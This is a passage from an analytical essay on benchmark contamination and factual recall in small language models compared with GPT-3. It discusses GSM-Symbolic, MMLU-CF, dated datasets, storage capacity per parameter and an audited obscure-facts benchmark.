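A score on 100 questions has a standard error of up to five points, which is large compared with most of the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's average over the 50 altered sets with its score on the original problems, and treated the original score as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, used their paper as a case study in statistical errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of GSM-Symbolic that extensive testing would add little to its main point, but conceded that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

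One way to check whether a model's higher score on the original problems is due to chance is to treat them as one more set from the same templates. Phi-2's scores on the 50 altered sets have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and its original score is more than three standard deviations above their average, which is hard to explain by chance. Mistral 7B's original score is about two standard deviations above its average on the altered sets, and Mathstral's is 1.7 above.

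*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the open models with a more suitable analysis. Its statistical model gives each template its own level of difficulty and estimates whether the altered versions are harder than the originals. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The other 12 may still have memorised some questions, because 100 templates are too few to detect a drop of two or three points.

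They also found that the altered problems contain larger numbers than GSM8K's, although the GSM-Symbolic team had tried to keep them similar. They measured this with

γ = sum of log₁₀(n) over the whole numbers n in the question

For the farmer's 48 eggs and boxes of 6, γ is 1.68 + 0.78, or 2.46. With 852 eggs and boxes of 12, it is 4.01. The problem still takes one division and the answer is still whole, but the arithmetic is harder. When the analysis accounted for γ, altering the problems no longer had a significant effect for half of the eight remaining models.

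The prompt also mattered. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompts, two of which had the model write a short Python program so that the computer did the arithmetic. Five of the eight models, including Llama 3 8B and Mathstral 7B, showed no significant change with any of the four. Phi-2 still showed a significant change with both prompts that asked for an answer in ordinary language. It also did worse on GSM1k, so the evidence of an inflated GSM8K score is stronger for Phi-2 than for any of the other models. For most small models, larger numbers and an awkward prompt could explain as much of the drop as memorization does.

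### New multiple-choice questions

In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft built a replacement for MMLU that uses different questions. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites and had GPT-4o rate their difficulty from 0 to 9. Nearly a third of MMLU's questions were below level 4. The team wanted a harder test, so it chose questions with difficulty centred on level 6.

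It then reworded the chosen questions, shuffled their options and, in about half of the questions, replaced a random option with "None of the other choices". If the replaced option had been correct, the new phrase became the right answer.

Small models score much lower on the result than on MMLU. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 68.4% to 57.3% and Mistral 7B Instruct from 60.3% to 50.7%. GPT-4o fell even further, from 88.0% to 73.4%. The paper presents its low scores as a sign that the benchmark is free of contamination, but the team deliberately made the test harder, and it also reports how much each alteration contributed. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the steps were:

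| Version of the test | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.1 | – |
| New, harder questions | 63.8 | −4.3 |
| Reworded | 62.3 | −1.5 |
| Options shuffled | 61.8 | −0.5 |
| "None of the other choices" added | 57.1 | −4.7 |

Of the 11-point fall, only the two points lost to rewording and shuffling are a reasonable measure of memory for these questions. The last step makes the test harder even for a model that has never seen it, because the model can no longer pick the best option on the list without deciding whether it is right. The new questions in the first step are harder, and the model may also have memorised some of MMLU's, so that drop can't be attributed to memory alone.

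GPT-4o lost 1.9 points to rewording and shuffling, about the same as Llama. The paper suggests that the alterations hurt smaller models more, but the three steps together lowered GPT-4o's score by 6.4 points and Llama's by 6.7, a difference of only 0.3 points.

No GPT-3 score on MMLU-CF is available, but GPT-3 would probably have scored lower on it than the 43.9% it got on the easier MMLU. Even at 43.9%, it would be 13 points behind Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 17 behind Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which scored 61.3%. The fine-tuned GPT-3, which scored 53.9% on MMLU, would be at least three points behind Llama and seven behind Qwen. These estimates are cautious because they use GPT-3's scores on the easier test, but both small models have also had post-training.

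MMLU-CF's best feature may be that it allows later models to be tested on public and secret questions of similar difficulty. The team divided 20,000 questions into two similar halves, published one and kept the other secret. Before publication, almost every model tested scored within one point of its own result when switched from one half to the other. If a later model does clearly better on the public half, difficulty can't be the reason. The questions came from public websites, though, so both halves may have been in a model's training data in their original wording, and the comparison would not reveal that.

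### Datasets from before and after training

A test's release date can also help reveal contamination, without anyone writing new questions. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) ran 12 models on 16 classification datasets for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each model, they separated the datasets released before its training data ended from those released after, and counted how often the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label.

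Models beat this baseline much more often on the older datasets, with or without examples in the prompt. The researchers attribute this to task contamination, meaning that the model's training data included examples of the task. This is more like practicing the test's format than seeing its questions in advance.

Their study is one of the few to test the original GPT-3 on material clearly newer than its training data. Seven of the datasets, on subjects ranging from wills to metaphors in the news, came out after that data ended. GPT-3 didn't significantly beat the majority baseline on any of them (the baseline always gives the most common answer). Neither did LLaMA on the three datasets that were new to it. The results therefore can't show whether LLaMA was better than GPT-3 at unfamiliar tasks.

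To check whether the newer datasets were simply harder, Li and Flanigan looked at how well smaller language models did after training on each dataset, and found no relationship with its release date. But a model trained on a dataset learns what its labels mean, while GPT-3 had to work this out from a short prompt, so a task with unusual labels could be easy for the trained model and nearly impossible for GPT-3. The before-and-after pattern is good evidence that familiarity with a task matters, but the study doesn't show how many points familiarity added to any particular score.

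Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined whether the scores of thousands of open models shifted over time. For each of six tests, they fitted a curve for the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. They then checked whether more than 2% of models from the following months exceeded it. If leaked test questions were steadily accumulating in training data, scores at equal compute should gradually rise. On four tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the curve continued to fit well from mid-2024 to early 2025. This doesn't rule out earlier leaks, which would already have raised the curve.

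The hardest problems in MATH were the main exception. At 13 billion parameters, the fitted score near the top of the range rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. Better training in mathematics could explain this rise, but so could contamination, since MATH has been public since 2021.

A separate part of the study used the 2025 AIME, which took place in February of that year. The team collected scores for 90 leading models, some released before the competition and some after, and fitted

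logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after the competition)

The logit is the log-odds. If later models had memorised the 2025 problems, they should do better on them than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ should be above zero. A γ of 0.5, for example, would raise a score of 50% to 62%. The estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

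This is evidence against a large effect from leaked AIME problems, but not against a modest one. If the later models had also memorised more of MATH-500, their higher scores on it would make their AIME scores look less surprising than they should. The models tested were also leading ones, many far larger than 8 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for small models.

### New competitions and new text

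Competitions supply new problems every year, and experts write them to a fairly steady standard, but the problems are new only to models trained before they were published. The 2025 AIME was a clean test for DeepSeek-R1, which came out the month before. By the time TwIL-8B was released in November 2026, the problems had been public for 21 months, so its score of 88.3% is no more protected from leaks than a score on any other published test. The date to check is when the model's last round of training ended, including post-training, which can be much later than the cutoff of its pretraining data.

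In the completion test by Wu and colleagues, the Qwen3 8B base model could recite some of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 ones, so a score on the 2025 competition is a better guide to its ability. However, that competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the standard error can be as large as nine points.

LiveCodeBench avoids the annual wait by continually collecting new problems from programming contest sites. According to Zhao and colleagues, it has revealed drops in some models' scores, including DeepSeek's. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 beat GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, but that is strong evidence against memorisation only if every problem was published after the models' training ended.

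A researcher could compare the two models without questions by measuring each one's loss, in bits per byte, on articles published after both were trained. The result wouldn't depend on how well a model handles multiple-choice options or writes out solutions, and practice on a benchmark would help very little.

GPT-3 would have a different disadvantage in such a comparison. Its training data ended in 2019, so an article from late 2026 could include seven years of unfamiliar names and events, compared with only one or two years for a model trained on text up to 2025. The newer model could predict the article better just because it is more up to date. The earlier comparison on the Pile largely avoids this problem because the Pile's text dates from 2020 or before, but text that old may already be in the newer models' training data.

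## Factual knowledge and the limit set by model size

Skill can't make up for a missing fact, such as one about an event that happened after GPT-3's training data was collected. Small models should be weakest on facts because they have less room to store them. Questions that test only factual recall are therefore a good way to check whether small models outscore GPT-3 because they have stored more facts.

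### Why facts take up room

Someone who can add single digits and carry can add any two three-digit numbers. That short rule replaces a table of 810,000 answers, so a model that learns it saves a lot of space. Better training can help a small model learn such rules.

No such rule gives the founding year of Hunan Normal University, which is 1938. A model that knows roughly when universities were founded can narrow the answer to about 500 plausible years, but it still has to store about 9 bits of information to pick the right one (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Most knowledge lies between these extremes, since someone who understands photosynthesis can work out many facts about plants without memorising each one.

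### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and trained models from scratch on short biographies of them. Because the details were random, a model could reliably reproduce them only by storing them.

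The measurement compares the model's predictions with blind guessing. For a single detail it amounts to

bits learned = log₂(number of possible values × probability given to the true value)

There were 200 possible birth cities. A model that is certain of the right one has learned log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. If it gives the right city a probability of one half, it has learned 6.6 bits, and if it gives all 200 the same probability, it has learned nothing. All the details of one person add up to about 48 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li summed the bits over all the people, added the bits for the names, and divided by the number of parameters.

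When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their shape. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit. The wording of a fact could change each time, and the models could use the stored facts to answer questions. The longer version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), reports that no model exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter. With 100 appearances, a slightly updated GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as the newer LLaMA and Mistral architectures.

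The quality of the training text mattered much more. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge after 100 exposures to it, but only 1.3 times less after 1,000. Adding a special token at the start of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. Better filtering could therefore help a small model learn more facts, up to the limit set by its size.

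At 2 bits per parameter, that ceiling is 14 billion bits for a 7-billion-parameter model and 350 billion bits for a model of GPT-3's size. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The largest models in their main experiments had about half a billion parameters, so both ceilings are extrapolations. Morris and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, later estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise both ceilings but leave their 25-fold ratio unchanged.

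GPT-3 can't have come close to its storage limit. One of the invented biographies is about 70 tokens long. If GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens had consisted only of such biographies, with 100 for each person, they would have covered about 43 million people and 2 billion bits of information. That is about 1% of what 175 billion parameters could store at even 1 bit each. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 8B would have covered 50 times as much, far more than that model could store. The comparison is rough because real text repeats some facts millions of times and others once, and larger models need fewer repetitions. But it suggests that GPT-3 had much more capacity than its training could fill, so it may have stored far fewer than 25 times as many facts as a small model.

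A small model's ceiling is too low for it to store everything that MMLU's 57 subjects cover, but it can still memorise the test's answers. MMLU has about 14,000 questions with four options each, so each correct letter takes 2 bits and the whole answer key takes about 28,000 bits, or two millionths of a 7-billion-parameter model's ceiling. The model must also store enough to recognise each question, but even a hundred times as many bits would take up only 0.02% of the ceiling. This is why Llama 2 7B could reach 96% on MMLU after training on the test questions.

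### TriviaQA and Natural Questions

Two older tests measure recall of facts fairly directly. TriviaQA uses questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and Natural Questions uses real Google searches. In the closed-book versions, the model gets no text to consult and no options to choose from, so being good at picking answer letters doesn't help. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 64 solved examples in the prompt, and it scored 71.2% on TriviaQA and 29.9% on Natural Questions. The table compares these scores with those of small base models.

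| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Examples in the prompt | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (2020) | 71.2 | 29.9 | 64 | OpenAI |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 71.0 | 26.1 | 64 | Meta |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 73.7 | 29.5 | 64 | Meta |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 69.9 | 28.8 | 5 | Mistral |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 76.6 | 29.2 | 5 | Google |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 78.5 | – | 5 | Meta |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 63.9 | – | 5 | Mistral |

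The TriviaQA column is less reliable than it looks because the test has several versions. OpenAI used the questions tied to Wikipedia articles and submitted GPT-3's answers to a server that kept the correct ones hidden. Meta used a public set of Wikipedia questions for the scores above. LLaMA 7B scored only 57.6% on the different selection of questions in the original LLaMA paper. Mistral reported 69.9% for Mistral 7B, but Google measured 62.5% for the same model. Scores also depend on the number of examples in the prompt. Llama 2 7B scored 25.7% on Natural Questions with five examples, almost four points less than with 64, so Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B might have passed GPT-3 with more examples.

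Even so, small models have gained much less on factual recall than on exams. Llama 3 8B leads GPT-3 by 23 points on MMLU but by only 7 on TriviaQA. Qwen3 8B leads by 33 points on MMLU but trails by 7 on TriviaQA, though its TriviaQA score and GPT-3's may come from different versions of the test. On Natural Questions, none of the small models in the table outscores GPT-3.

A near-tie is still a considerable achievement for models this small, and it is about what we would expect from the exposure argument. Most trivia questions are about fairly well-known things, which appear many times in trillions of training tokens. The effect of limited capacity should be clearer on obscure facts.

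### Questions about obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 paper by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, introduced a test of 1,400 factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks what the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. The harder ones come mainly from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications.

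Li sorted the questions with six reference models of increasing size. The smallest model that could answer a question determined its tier, and the seventh tier was for questions that none of them could answer. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the revised version of the paper finds

accuracy ≈ 24.2% + 15.9 points × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

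so ten times the parameters adds about 16 points. Part of this relationship comes from the way Li chose the questions. He dropped any question that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, which favors questions that larger models answer better. But with only six reference models, that can hardly account for such a close fit across 93.

The formula predicts 39% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60% for one with 175 billion. GPT-3 itself would probably score below 60%, because the formula was fitted only to models from late 2023 or later, most of which had far more training text. The scored model most closely related to GPT-3 is GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later, post-trained model whose size OpenAI hasn't published.

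| Model | All tiers | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 37.6 | 88 | 45 | 19 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 43.8 | 96 | 61 | 36 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 42.2 | 94 | 55 | 25 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | 44.1 | 95 | 68 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 56.4 | 98 | 85 | 63 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2 | 99 | 94 | 75 | 48 |

(The scores are percentages.)

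Small models do nearly as well as larger ones on common facts but fall far behind on obscure ones. Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-OSS-120B tied at about 91% on MMLU-Redux, but GPT-OSS-120B got more than twice as many of the tier 4 facts right. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, scores about the same overall on these facts as Qwen3.5 9B, although exam scores rose a great deal between the two releases.

### The audit

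The first version of the paper attracted attention because Li also used the formula in reverse, to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers then reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two serious flaws.

The first problem was in the scoring. A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. The paper stated that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero, a step called flooring. A small model that answers 20% of a tier correctly, answers 60% wrongly and refuses the rest should score −0.4, but flooring makes its score 0. Small models guess wrongly more often, so flooring raised their scores most and made accuracy appear to rise more slowly with size. This made a closed model with a high score seem to need an enormous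 number of parameters.

The second flaw was in the questions. The auditors flagged 131 of the 1,400, or about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. These included a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, because other researchers had the same names. Some places also shared names, and some expected answers were out of date or open to dispute. The auditors couldn't check every question by hand, so they may have missed others.

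Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The auditors didn't consider this a good estimate either. They took the change as evidence that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li accepted both the criticism and the conclusion. He said AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before he posted the paper.

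The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers, so flooring has no effect. It also leaves out 89 flawed questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The three estimates differ widely, but these uncertainties matter little for small open models, whose sizes are public.

### No clear gain over time at a fixed size

The result that matters most for small models survived the audit. Li had tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size by fitting

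accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

where c is the monthly improvement at a fixed size. In the first version, c was −0.10 points a month, too close to zero to indicate any trend. The auditors allowed each developer, and then each model family, its own baseline. They also removed the reasoning variants, left out the open reference models, and tried the scoring with and without flooring. In every case, c stayed within 0.4 points of zero. If factual recall followed the densing law, by which the parameters needed for a given performance halve every few months, c would have been about 1.2.

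*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* keeps this finding in its revised version. For 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it now estimates c at 0.13 points a month (95% range −0.04 to 0.33), while the densing law predicts 1.29. The paper calls this a falsification of the law, but the auditors point out that the law was never meant to cover the recall of obscure facts.

The estimated gain is indistinguishable from zero, but the data don't rule out a modest improvement. They do rule out one as fast as the densing law predicts. At the top of the range, accuracy would rise by about 4 points a year, the same gain as almost doubling the model's size. Without the six smallest models, the estimate rises to 0.20 points a month and comes close to statistical significance.

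Refusals could also hide a gain in knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B answered 26% of the tier 4 questions correctly, compared with 36% for the older Llama 3 8B. But it answered only 12% incorrectly, compared with 35%, so it declined to answer far more often and may know some of the facts it didn't state. If newer models generally refuse more, the revised scoring underestimates their knowledge. However, the original scoring, which treated refusals more favorably, showed no upward trend either.

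The paper makes the same calculation for other tests, using scores that developers published for some of the open models:

| Test | Models | Gain at a fixed size, points per month |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |

The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models, but it agrees with the result for Li's own questions. Scores have barely changed on questions that a model can answer only by recall, while they have risen by about 24 points a year on GPQA's difficult science questions.

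Li attributes the difference to skills such as reasoning and following instructions, which better training can fit into fewer parameters. That is probably part of it, but practice with the test format and leaked questions would produce the same pattern, because both raise scores on well-known multiple-choice tests without teaching a model obscure facts, such as when a provincial museum opened. At equal training compute, newer models had no significant lead on MMLU under cloze scoring, so some of the monthly gain on MMLU is likely due to practice. The contrast with obscure facts shows that a large increase in stored knowledge did not cause the recent gains, but it doesn't show how much of them came from skill, practice or leaks.

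It also provides little evidence about the years before September 2023, when small models first caught up with GPT-3. They probably learned more facts in that period, because they trained on several times as much text and LLaMA 7B already came close to GPT-3 on TriviaQA. Since then, small models seem to have improved mainly at using a fairly constant stock of facts.

### Reasoning and search

Extra reasoning does little to make up for a shortage of stored facts. In 30 comparisons of the same model with and without written-out reasoning, Li found an average gain of 2.3 points, but no gain in the hardest tier. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a weakly stored fact, but it can't produce a founding year that the model never stored.

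A search tool can supply facts that a small model hasn't stored. To look up a company's founding year, for example, the model only needs to write a query, find the right passage and read it correctly, which are the kinds of skills that training has improved. Developers then have less reason to fill a small model's parameters with obscure facts. The limit on stored knowledge therefore matters much less in everyday use, at least when the model is online and can find a source that contains the answer.

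The model also has to search when it can't answer from memory, and small models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer instead of guessing. In tier 5, Mistral's Ministral 8B answered 88% of the questions incorrectly, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 3% incorrectly and declined almost all the rest. Both answered few questions correctly, but a model that invents an answer is less likely to look it up.

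Search would have helped GPT-3 too, although its short context window left little room for web pages. A fair comparison would therefore give both models the same search tool or give it to neither. On public benchmarks, it would also have to block pages that contain the test, since a model with web access could look up the answers even if it had memorised none of them.
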